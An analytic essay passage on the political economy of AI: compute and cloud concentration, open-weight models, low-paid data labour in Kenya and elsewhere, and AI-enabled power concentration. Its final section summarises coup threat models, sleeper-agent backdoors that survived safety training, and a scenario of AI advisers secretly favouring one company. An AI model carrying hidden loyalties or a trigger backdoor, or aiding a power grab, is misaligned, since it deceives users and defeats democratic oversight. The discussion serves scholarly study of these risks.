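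Now suppose F doubles to $20 billion while R grows by half, to $90 billion. The gross profit is $45 billion, and 45/20 = 2.25, so there is room for only two companies. If all three stayed, each would earn $15 billion in gross profit and spend $20 billion. If one leaves, the other two each make $2.5 billion after costs. Customers are spending more than before but have fewer companies to choose from. If F doubled again and R again grew by half, there would be room for only one.

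Vipra and Myers West reported in 2023 that chip design costs were also growing faster than the semiconductor market, at 24% a year compared with 7%. If both rates held and nothing else changed, the market would have room for half as many chip designers after about five years.

But the formula is too simple to predict how many companies will survive. A company can choose to stay a little behind the leaders and spend less on training. Companies can also raise prices when a competitor leaves, which increases m. And they can lose money for years if investors let them. The formula implies that Anthropic should have gone out of business, since it spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its revenue was $4.5 billion, according to reports cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

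Anthropic relied on investors to keep operating, and two of the most important, Google and Amazon, were also its suppliers. In 2023, Google invested $300 million for a tenth of the company, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Both have since invested more. Anthropic rents most of its compute from them, so some of their investment comes back to them as rent.

Vipra and Myers West describe how cloud companies offer AI laboratories large discounts early on, sometimes before the laboratory has a product, and often take a stake in return. The discount helps the laboratory get started, and it also leads the laboratory to build everything on one company's servers.

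Microsoft's deal with OpenAI went furthest. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier for years, and in 2023 it invested another $10 billion. By mid-2025 OpenAI could rent elsewhere, but the AI Now Institute reports that Microsoft still had access to its intellectual property and was entitled to 20% of its revenue. Microsoft could also effectively block OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI had some leverage too, because a clause would let its board withhold its most advanced technology from Microsoft.

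In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), the economist Cecilia Rikap offers a wider theory of such relationships. She describes "intellectual monopolies", companies that turn knowledge that universities, suppliers and start-ups help to produce into assets that only they control. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's work fits this description well, because Microsoft gained the knowledge without buying the company. An index that counts the two as separate competitors does not measure this kind of influence.

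Rikap's theory fits less well when the smaller company can bargain. By 2026 OpenAI was renting computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and in April of that year it renegotiated its arrangement with Microsoft. Anthropic also added CoreWeave and SpaceX as suppliers in 2026, although SpaceX owns xAI, which makes a competing model. Both developers have become less dependent on any single cloud company but still depend on cloud companies as a group.

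Nvidia has an interest in keeping the cloud companies from growing too strong. Four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI, and several of them are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. In 2022 Nvidia gave CoreWeave early access to its newest chips, and it later invested $100 million in the company. CoreWeave then used the chips as collateral to borrow $2.3 billion. Nearly all of CoreWeave's business came from large technology companies such as Microsoft, according to documents for its 2025 share sale, even though it had looked like a new competitor to the big cloud companies.

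Sometimes a large company buys a smaller one. Google bought DeepMind, and Vipra and Myers West say DeepMind agreed to the sale mainly because of the cost of compute. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the chatbot start-up Inflection, to run a new AI division without buying the start-up, so a list of completed takeovers would omit the deal.

### Data from the web and from users

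Data is harder to measure than chips because the companies with the most of it rarely sell it. Early developers could copy most of the public web for free. According to Economic Policy, an estimated 79% of major US news sites have since blocked OpenAI's web crawler, the program that collects their pages. New companies now have less free text available, while Google, Microsoft and Meta have large private collections from their other businesses.

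Users also provide data. When people rate an answer or rephrase a question, a developer can use this to improve the next model, which may attract more users and therefore more data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) expresses this loop as a ratio, η/μ, where η is how strongly use improves a model and μ is how fast the data loses its value. Several companies can coexist when the ratio is below a critical value, but above it the industry tends toward a monopoly, even if no company breaks any rules.

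The paper argues that the ratio was low when developers trained mostly on public data, and that training on human ratings and on text from other AI models has raised it. This result is theoretical and depends on where the industry stands relative to the threshold. OpenAI did not pull steadily away from its competitors despite ChatGPT's enormous early lead in users, which suggests that the loop is not very strong.

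One reason may be that a developer cannot easily keep what it learns from users to itself. A competitor can send the developer's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to the AI Now Institute, many people believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's o1. If so, OpenAI's users indirectly helped train DeepSeek's model.

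### What open-weight models leave closed

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that open-weight models, which anyone can download without permission, do not solve the problem of concentrated control. In their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they break AI down into models, data, labor, software frameworks and computing power. A company can open its models and keep control of most of the rest.

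Widder and his colleagues grant that openness has real uses. People can examine, reuse and build on an open model if the company has released enough of it. But training a comparable model from scratch, or running one for millions of people, still takes data, hidden labor and a great deal of compute. They conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Akimitsu draws the same lesson from their paper, that talk of open models obscures who owns the infrastructure.

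They also argue that companies can profit from openness. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models, and later handed it to a foundation that Meta still helps fund. When outsiders write software with a company's tools, the company can easily use their work in its own products. Cloud companies also profit from open models by renting out the servers that run them.

Recent figures support the distinction between models and infrastructure. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, although Chinese companies own only a small part of the world's compute. Both can be true because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines. For example, a model developed in Hangzhou may run on a server owned by an American company.

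The critics are right about infrastructure, but open weights still reduce developers' power over users. The developer of a closed model can raise its price, change its behavior or refuse to serve a customer. A developer can't do any of this to someone who already has a copy of an open model's parameters and a machine to run them on. Even cloud companies have little leverage over users of small models, which run on ordinary computers. They have more over users of large models, which need more powerful hardware.

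Control over how people find and download open models is also changing hands. Most developers share them through Hugging Face, a website that also provides tools for running them. In 2023 it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Amazon that steered its users toward Amazon's cloud. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web.

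Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise, since every popular open model gives people another reason to buy chips. It has less reason to treat competing chips equally. Hugging Face could remain free and still make a model easiest to run on Nvidia's hardware. Open licenses usually let developers move their files to another site, but developers would have to persuade their users to move as well.

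### Rivalry among model makers

The best evidence against the critics is competition in the market for models. Epoch AI counts 17 changes in the lead in AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. The price of a given level of capability has also fallen. Korinek and Vipra feared that one or two AI providers might come to control a significant part of the economy, but so far the market for models has not moved in that direction.

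The leader can change often without newcomers getting in, since a small group of companies can take turns. But four months is a short lead, and a customer willing to wait can avoid the leaders altogether. The AI Now Institute's remark that the important companies have hardly changed is true of the American frontier developers, but it has little bearing on the Chinese ones, which released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, compared with 68 from American organizations.

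Prices can fall while costs rise because F, in the earlier formula, falls for companies content to catch up with an older model but keeps rising for those that want to lead. Vipra and Myers West cite an OpenAI estimate that in 2020 developers needed 44 times less compute to match a 2012 model than the original had needed. Better chips alone would have explained a reduction of only 11 times. Better methods make it cheaper to match earlier performance, and companies at the frontier combine the same methods with bigger budgets to go further.

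In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest for what appeared to be a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% in a day, wiping out $589 billion of its value, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors seem to have thought that cheap models would hurt the company that sold the chips and help those that could put AI into products people already used.

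The AI Now Institute thinks the cloud companies benefit if compute stays scarce, because they can charge a lot for it, and also if models become more efficient. Greater efficiency would lower the companies' own costs, and people might use so much more AI that total demand for compute would still grow. Such a rise in demand is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. This account fits Epoch AI's finding that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

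The institute's argument leaves out a third possibility, that the companies build the data centers but attract too few customers. They would then have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment that ages quickly. The institute has reason to take this possibility seriously, since it calls the AI boom a bubble. Large companies would probably survive such a crash better than small ones and could buy up what was left, but that is a weaker claim than saying they cannot lose.

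Competition between model makers can therefore coexist with concentration among their suppliers. The competition protects people who use AI against any one developer, but not against a supplier that all the developers need. A dominant supplier may even encourage competition among its customers. Nvidia would rather sell to ten competing customers than to two powerful ones, which helps explain its favorable treatment of CoreWeave.

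Such a supplier can block other companies' work more than it can direct it. ASML could refuse to service TSMC's machines, but it does not make chips, and neither company makes a leading AI model. Google comes closest to having the whole chain, with its own chip designs, a quarter of the world's compute, a leading laboratory and a search engine to distribute the results, but it still needs an outside factory to make its chips. Governments can also intervene at several points. Vipra and Myers West report that in 2023 ASML needed the Dutch government's permission to repair some of the machines it had sold to China.

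Many of these bottlenecks are reversible in principle. Akimitsu compares where minerals lie in the ground with where companies refine them, and finds that refining is always more concentrated. China has about 1% of the world's cobalt reserves but does 79% of the refining. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but throw away almost all the gallium they could recover from it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium and stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. They could start again, but new plants take years to build, while an export ban can take effect the same day. Producers would also need some assurance that China will not undercut them once the plants open.

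## Who does the work: the feminist analysis of AI labor

AI developers need people to label, rate and correct data, and they pay many of those people very little. Suppliers of a cheap input can still have bargaining power. China, for example, can use gallium to make demands because chipmakers have few other suppliers. Whether data workers could also make demands depends on what they contribute and how easily developers could replace them with other workers or machines.

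### From a photograph to a trained model

*Ghost Work* (2019) is by Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, both at Microsoft Research. It describes how Justin, a father at home with two young sons, labels pictures for money around preschool and nap times. One of his tasks involved camelback couches, a curved-back style that search engines had to be trained to recognize.

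The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif* explains that companies get such labels from outsourcing firms, which hire workers on site, and from online platforms, which offer tasks to freelancers at home. On the best-known platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a company's software can post a task, check the answers and pay the workers without anyone at the company speaking to them. Workers like Justin get instructions of no more than two sentences and have seconds to claim a job before someone else does. Justin did not know what a camelback couch was, so he spent a long time looking up furniture terms without pay.

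A search engine needs at least a few hundred photographs labeled "camelback couch". A program can then compare the shapes in a new picture with those in the labeled ones, and sort any number of couches without Justin's help.

This kind of work pays little. Joan, who checks pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive, makes about $40 in a ten-hour day on MTurk, and it took her years of practice to earn that much. According to Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019), only 4% of MTurk workers make more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) recorded how 100 MTurk workers spent their time. The median worker made $3.76 an hour while doing tasks. But the workers spent a third of their time on unpaid chores, such as looking for tasks and messaging clients, and counting that time lowers the median to $2.83.

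People who rate chatbots do a similar job. A rater reads two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A means 73%. Whenever a rater picks B, the training program lowers A's score a little relative to B's. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model can score millions of answers without the developer paying the raters again.

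*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) shows how valuable the work of a small group of people can be. OpenAI had about 40 contractors write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. Raters preferred the resulting model to GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### What the fieldwork found

*Ghost Work* draws on a five-year study of four platforms, for which Gray and Suri's team did more than 200 interviews and collected tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in India and the United States. They also found people who step in after a model is in use. When Uber's software can't match a driver's selfie to his stored photograph, perhaps because he has shaved off his beard, a worker in Hyderabad may have to compare the two before a timer runs out. Gray and Suri estimate that about one in every hundred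 Uber pickups in the United States depends on checks like this.

In a national survey run with the Pew Research Center, 30% of gig workers said that at least one client had failed to pay them. Many workers also saw benefits in the work, such as avoiding a commute, staying near their families or gaining experience. Depending on the platform, between 29% and 54% gave something other than money as their main reason for doing it.

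*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, draws on hundreds of interviews and thousands of hours of fieldwork, according to its publisher, Canongate. In a related newspaper article, *Meet Mercy and Anita* (Muldoon, Graham and Cant, 2024), they report that African data workers earn just over a dollar an hour.

Their most detailed evidence is in *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a study of Sama. Sama is an outsourcing company that labels data in Kenya and Uganda and advertises itself as an ethical employer that pays a living wage. The researchers interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama arranged most of these interviews, which could have biased the results in the company's favor, so the researchers also spoke to current and former workers they found themselves.

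Sama's own staff calculated that a living wage in Kenya was 27,469 shillings a month in 2022, about $201. One worker showed the researchers a pay slip for $173, and another said newcomers started on $146. Employees worked ten-hour days, including an hour of breaks, and some worked unpaid overtime to meet their targets. Managers said most contracts ran for a year, but most workers reported contracts of one or three months. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months.

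Sama's workers were still better off than many of their neighbors. In a three-year randomized trial, MIT researchers found that people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not. Workers who had been at competing companies said Sama was among the better employers. After seeing the preliminary findings, Sama raised everyone's base pay to the living wage, extended its standard contract to 12 months and took steps to end unpaid overtime. Muldoon and colleagues confirmed the changes with some workers.

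Sama had already drawn attention in 2023, when Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that its Kenyan workers had labeled deeply disturbing text to make ChatGPT less toxic. The journalists' network GIJN recounts that the workers earned less than $2 an hour and that the material harmed their mental health.

The journalist Karen Hao followed such workers for years. With Andrea Paola Hernández, she investigated platforms that recruited in Venezuela, Kenya and the Philippines. Longreads' *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) quotes one of their interviewees, a computer science student in Nairobi who called the pay "totally unfair" because a model cannot predict properly unless someone has labeled its data well. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao describes Venezuelans who turned to data work to survive hyperinflation because clients abroad paid in dollars. She argues that AI companies resemble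 empires, partly because they exploit labor in poor countries while promising to make labor unnecessary.

In *Too early to tell*, a review of Hao's book, Dessewffy objects that the AI industry did not create these conditions. He argues that it entered a world economy that was already very unequal, where it exploits people and sometimes makes things worse, but also gives them some real choices. His example is a lesbian couple in Kenya whom Hao interviewed, and he thinks their story is not simply one of victims and villains. He is right that AI companies did not cause Venezuela's collapse, but Hao's criticism doesn't depend on that, because an employer can take advantage of a crisis it did not cause.

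In most of this research, academics or journalists ask the questions. The Data Workers' Inquiry instead pays data workers to study their own workplaces for two to four months, as *Our Methodology* explains. The project takes its name from a questionnaire that Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. So far 19 workers have taken part, presenting their findings in films, podcasts and comics as well as reports. The organizers choose people who already belong to unions, works councils or similar groups. These workers can describe things an outsider would miss, but union members are probably less content than other workers, so their accounts can't be taken as typical.

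Not all online work pays poorly. Kässi and Melia (2023) analyzed about 115,000 projects by 28,000 Indian freelancers on one platform. About two-thirds of the freelancers never got a job, but those who did earned fairly high hourly wages. They did many kinds of work, not data work in particular. This suggests that an average hourly wage can hide the main problem for most of these freelancers, which was having no work at all.

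### More experts and more machine-made data

Current models can recognize objects as specific as a camelback couch, so developers now need workers for other tasks. Muldoon and colleagues found in 2023 that more complex work was already moving from platforms to outsourcing firms, which could promise greater accuracy. Managers at Sama's center in Gulu, Uganda, had begun to prefer graduates, although the company's stated purpose was to hire people with few opportunities.

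Demand for expertise has since grown much stronger. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators, according to Business Insider, and announced that it would hire many more specialists. The next month Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, said its contractors made more than $85 an hour on average. Data work now includes some well-paid jobs, but few of the people who labeled photographs can get them.

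Gender also affects who gets the better tasks. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 data annotators in Latin America and found a divided market with unequal access to skilled work. Women there carry what Mushro calls a triple burden of unpaid care, financial insecurity and irregular platform work. The survey was small and exploratory, and Mushro lists a company, Sapien AI, as an affiliation.

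Developers are also replacing some human judgments with machine ones. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes giving a model a short list of principles and having it judge which of two answers was less harmful, a job human raters had done before. People still rated the answers for helpfulness. DeepSeek went further in early 2025 with R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check, without people writing examples of reasoning for it. But its reasoning was hard to read, and people edited some of the training examples for R1, the more polished model.

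These methods work best where a program can check whether an answer is right. It is far easier to automate testing code than assessing whether advice to a grieving parent is kind. The models that rate answers were also trained on human writing and earlier human ratings. Developers therefore still depend on people, but they may need fewer new human judgments for each improvement.

### What feminist theory adds to a wage study

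Economists can explain much of the low pay without feminist theory. About a tenth of the clients on MTurk post 98 to 99% of the tasks, so workers have few clients to choose from. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Arindrajit Dube, Suri and colleagues estimate that a client who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of its workers. Economists have also studied unpaid housework since the 1960s, usually as a household's choice about how to use its time.

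Feminists ask who benefits from unpaid work and why some people have little choice about doing it. In *Wages Against Housework* (1975), Silvia Federici argued that a housewife produces something employers need, a worker who is fed, rested and able to return the next day. Employers don't pay her for this, and people treat it as love or part of a woman's nature. Federici demanded wages for housework largely so that women could refuse it, since it is hard to refuse work that people don't recognize as work. Fraser's account of capitalism builds on similar ideas.

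This helps explain who does data work at home. Joan moved in with her 81-year-old mother, who was too frail to live alone after knee surgery, and started on MTurk a year later. In Bangalore, Kala, who trained as an electrical engineer, checks text for Microsoft between cooking and helping her sons with homework. She asks the boys whether unfamiliar English phrases are indecent, so Microsoft gets three people's judgment but pays only one of them. Anyone studying only wages would miss the care work that keeps Joan and Kala at home and the unpaid help from Kala's sons.

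The evidence from Sama is even clearer. Workers told Muldoon and colleagues that managers avoided paying for maternity leave by putting pregnant women on the bench shortly before they were due. One worker said this had happened to five to seven friends. Sama had promised three months' paid leave, and withholding it left the mother and her family to bear the cost of having a child. Other workers said that managers demanded sex in return for jobs. A study of wages would have missed all this, because the researchers heard of no difference in pay between men and women.

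More than 70% of the workers on UHRS, the Microsoft platform that Kala uses, are men. Feminist analysis still applies to them because they also depend on care at home, and because their work is "feminized" in Haraway's sense, meaning that employers can take them on and dismiss them at will.

In *Feminism, Labour and Digital Media* (2016), Kylie Jarrett extends the analysis to people who use social media. She compares their unpaid activity to housework because both create value for companies while also mattering to the people who do them. Someone who posts photographs of a new baby helps keep a family close, and also gives the platform data and a reason for relatives to visit. An economist would usually say that users exchange their data and attention for a free service. Jarrett's comparison adds that people rarely bargain over what the company gets because they enjoy the activity and feel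 obliged to others to keep it up.

In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora argue that companies hide their workers because customers have long wanted service without having to think about servants, many of whom were enslaved or colonized people. In their account, companies now promise this with robots and AI, and can keep the promise only if the workers behind the machine stay out of sight. Amazon once advertised MTurk as "artificial artificial intelligence", a joke about people pretending to be software. Ordinary labor economics explains why a company wants cheap workers better than it explains why customers might pay more for a product if they don't see the workers. Companies also have more mundane reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding responsibility for bad conditions.

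Klein and D'Ignazio want everyone who builds or studies AI to make this labor visible. They also propose consent as a new principle, which would give a say to people who never did data work but whose writing or pictures end up in training data. In *Explaining the ghosts*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) suggest that when a system explains its output to a user, it should include a map of the people who labeled its data and who maintain it. Such a map could give customers a reason to complain, but it would not change the workers' contracts.

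D'Ignazio has since become more pessimistic. "Under the current political economy of AI, I don't think feminist AI is possible," she said at a Stanford event, according to the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*. In her view, feminism is about the unequal distribution of power, and today's AI concentrates land, water, energy and capital further, which better data or more women engineers would not change. She wants people to govern and own data and infrastructure differently, including the servers, and points to her MIT lab's project with activists who document feminicide, the killing of women because they are women, in Latin America.

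A project of that size does not show that anyone could train a frontier model on feminist terms. D'Ignazio thinks people could do much of what AI is for with far less computing, so she could reply that many useful tasks don't need a frontier model. If she is right, Klein and D'Ignazio's principles can improve small projects, but the largest companies will not become feminist by adopting them.

### Objections and replies

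Data work seems to be a shrinking share of the cost of AI. Muldoon and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that it took up 80% of the time in a typical AI project, but that figure predates chatbots and refers to time, not money. Reuters reported that Surge AI and Scale AI, two of the biggest suppliers of human-labeled data, had combined revenues of about $2 billion in 2024. Four technology companies planned to invest more than 300 times as much in 2026. These two suppliers don't account for all data work, and the years differ, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

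Feminists can answer that a low price doesn't make work unimportant. Employers pay nothing for housework, yet they could not manage without it. The low cost of data work also weakens the excuse that developers can't afford to pay workers more, since a developer that spends billions on chips could double what it pays for labels with little effect on its total costs. This is a good reply to the view that cheap work must be unproductive, but it doesn't prove that data workers have power, which depends on whether developers can replace them.

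The objection about free services is that users get more than they give. In an experiment by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019), the median American would have wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, far more than any search company makes from an ordinary user. Jarrett would reply that people can value an activity and still have no say in what a company does with it. Workers and users can also gain from an arrangement and still reasonably object to how the gains are divided. Sama's workers, for example, earned 40% more than they otherwise would have, but directors in North America earned about 125 times as much as the people labeling data, according to an estimate from Glassdoor.

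The comparison with housework is more open to objection. A baby has to be fed, whereas most people could stop posting on Instagram without endangering anyone. Housework also takes many hours, and women have done far more of it than men, while both men and women produce data just by looking something up. Jarrett's comparison explains reasonably well how companies benefit from unpaid activity that people find meaningful. It does not show that users are exploited as severely as housewives were, or that they could shut down the economy by refusing to take part.

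### Could data workers refuse?

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* claims that without data workers "we would not have AI tools such as ChatGPT". That was true of ChatGPT as OpenAI built it. Gray and Suri argue more generally that whenever engineers automate a task, they find new ones that still need people, so the need for human labor moves but never disappears. They call this the paradox of automation's last mile. The change from labeling couches to grading legal advice fits this well. But the new tasks may not need many people, and they may need different people, as when lawyers grade the legal advice instead of the workers who labeled the couches.

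Developers can also replace one data worker with another. Senior managers at Sama told Muldoon and colleagues that at any time they might have 40,000 job applications, 2,000 people who had finished the training course and another 1,000 on the bench. Sama employed 2,000 to 4,000 people in East Africa. If they had all walked out, the company could have trained replacements fairly quickly, and a client in a hurry could have moved its contract to another country. Experts are harder to replace, but most of them have other jobs and less reason to strike.

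Striking workers also can't take back work they have already done. If they stopped rating answers, they could delay the next model or make it worse, but the developer would still have the current one and every rating it had paid for. Patients notice a nurses' strike the same day, but data workers might have to hold out for months before customers noticed anything.

Some data workers have begun to organize anyway. More than 150 Kenyans who had moderated content and labeled data agreed to form a union. Milagros Miceli, who leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, recalls supporting workers in Germany who founded a works council at Telus, a supplier to Meta, and others who set up a Data Labelers Association in Kenya. She also admits that the project could not fundamentally change most data workers' living conditions. Sama improved its working conditions after researchers showed its managers their findings,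 and negative publicity may have contributed as much to the improvement as any threat to stop work.

AI companies still need many people, including those who label and rate data, those who write what the models learn from, and those who care for all of them. In principle these people could refuse, so for now nobody can build or run AI entirely without other people's cooperation. But they would have to act together, in several countries, before AI could replace them.

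## From market dominance to lasting control over a society

Rulers depend on other people even more than AI companies do. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard the closed polling stations, clerks to stop sending out ballots and broadcasters to report that all is well. If enough of them refuse, the plan fails. Even a company that sells most of the world's AI chips can't give orders like these, and it could dominate its market for decades without ever being able to. Market dominance would lead to extreme power concentration only through a chain of four steps:

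1. A few people control the most capable AI systems.
2. AI replaces the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need.
3. Courts, elections and rivals fail to stop them.
4. Their control lasts, because nobody is able to undo it.

Stead and Hobbs describe much the same process in three parts: someone acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches it. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they treat power as the ability to get the outcomes one favors even when others resist. They distinguish political, economic, military and epistemic power (control over what people know and believe). Market shares measure only economic power. A billionaire can turn some of it into other kinds by funding a candidate or buying a newspaper, and AI could make this more reliable, since the candidate may now lose and the journalists may quit.

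### How a small group could seize power

The best-known account is a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, summarized in *AI-enabled coups* from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The report covers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. Davidson and his colleagues think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup with such systems, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

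"AI-Enabled Coups" lists three risk factors. The most obvious is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. Even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, and some soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, while some civil servants may warn the newspapers. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would not face either risk.

A developer might also train an AI system with hidden loyalties, so that it seems to serve all its users but secretly favors one person. As evidence that this might be possible, *AI-enabled power grabs*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in their input. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior. But reacting to a trigger is fairly simple, and the experiment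 doesn't show that a model could advance one person's interests for years, in situations its trainer never foresaw, without anyone noticing.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use the capabilities that would make a coup possible. The critics' work on ownership is most relevant to this factor. A company necessarily has a new model before its customers do, and companies already use some models they have not released to the public.

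Hadshar (2025), in the 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*, argues that with enough AI workers, leaders of large undertakings would no longer have to convince huge numbers of people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

Hadshar sees other dangers besides a coup. A company could become rich enough to ignore governments, or people could lose the ability to find out what was happening and organize against it. She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and subtly favor Apex. When the president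 tries to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and citizens who consult their own AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could take charge openly but do not need to.

Hadshar's story is a more extreme version of Whittaker's account of capture, in which a company funds the experts who advise the government. Here the company builds the AI systems that give the advice.

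Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-driven power concentration, and their publications are not independent. She co-wrote the report on coups, the shorter 80,000 Hours profile relies heavily on that report, and Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments. Agreement among these publications is therefore weak evidence that their claims are right.

### When a small lead becomes a large one

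A company or country might also gain power by outgrowing everyone else, though Hadshar notes that no company earns even 1% of the world's income. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a toy example of how a modest lead could grow. They consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and progress keeps accelerating.

Two economies, A and B, grow along the same curve, but A is one step ahead. At time t, A's size is e^((t+1)²) and B's is e^(t²), where e is about 2.718. The ratio of A's size to B's is therefore e^((t+1)² − t²), which simplifies to e^(2t+1).

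| Time t | Size of B | Size of A | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 |

B reaches each size exactly one step after A, but its share of the combined economy shrinks because the growth rate keeps rising. With ordinary growth, where both economies double at every step, A would stay twice as large as B. In the example, A reaches 99% of the combined economy at about t = 1.8, but only after growing to more than 900 times its original size.

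MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say how long a step is. They assume that nothing slows A down, such as a shortage of energy or materials, and that B never shortens its lag. If B copied enough of A's methods to be only a quarter of a step behind at t = 2, A would be about 4 times as large as B instead of 148 times. AI developers copy one another, which is one reason the best open-weight models are only about four months behind. But a four-month lead would be a much bigger advantage in an economy that doubled every month than it is now.

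The example also leaves out how a larger economy would give A control over B. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, a bigger gap than any in the table, but the United States still can't control North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbor. A would need a way to overcome such defenses or make B dependent on it.

Explosive growth isn't necessary for power to concentrate, either. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but disastrous case in which the economy might even shrink. He fears that people competing with AI will stop learning difficult skills, so that their productivity collapses. Meanwhile, a few AI companies, merged into the security apparatus of the United States and China, could cut off whole countries from essential software. He compares this to a national strike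 by companies instead of workers.

### If AI needs hidden workers, could anyone rule without them?

The critics' work on hidden labor is hard to reconcile with the prospect of lasting control. Hadshar argues that if AI did all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would no longer "have any bite". But Gray and Suri think that automation always creates new tasks for people. If this remains true of every future system, people will always have some work to withhold, which makes permanent control over them less likely. If automation eventually stops creating such tasks, hidden labor will have been only a stage in the development of AI. Critics who say that AI will always need people, but also warn that its owners will soon be able to ignore everyone else, need to explain how both could be true.

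They could reply that workers can be indispensable and still have no power. Planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people, and slavery lasted there for more than two centuries. Data workers are free to quit, but companies can easily replace them. So even if AI always depends on workers, those workers may not be able to stop whoever owns it.

But the planters also needed overseers, patrols and militias to keep enslaved people from escaping or rebelling. A ruler depends both on the people who produce things and on the people who enforce orders, and AI might replace the enforcers first. The ruler could still rely on badly paid people to label data and mine cobalt. These workers could strike, but they could not sway the machines enforcing the ruler's orders by appealing to conscience. This arrangement would require much less automation than Hadshar's extreme case, and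 it is compatible with everything the critics have found about hidden labor. It resembles Haraway's divided society, except that most people would be overworked rather than redundant.

Enforcement need not be fully automatic, either. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. If the officers were telling the truth, they could still refuse each strike but had almost no time to find a reason to.

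Feminist political economists can also explain why replacing workers could weaken governments' support for public services. Governments pay for schools and clinics partly because they need healthy workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Hadshar worries that governments would lose this motive if AI companies supplied most of their revenue. Carvalho thinks that economic and political elites would have reason to undo public education, and no selfish reason to pay a basic income to people who had lost their jobs.

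Capitalism, as Fraser describes it, depends on the care it undermines. This contradiction would disappear if the owners of AI no longer needed workers, because they could then neglect care indefinitely without hurting themselves. People would lose one of their best means of forcing change. Nurses could still strike, but a strike would put pressure on a government only if the government minded that patients were suffering.

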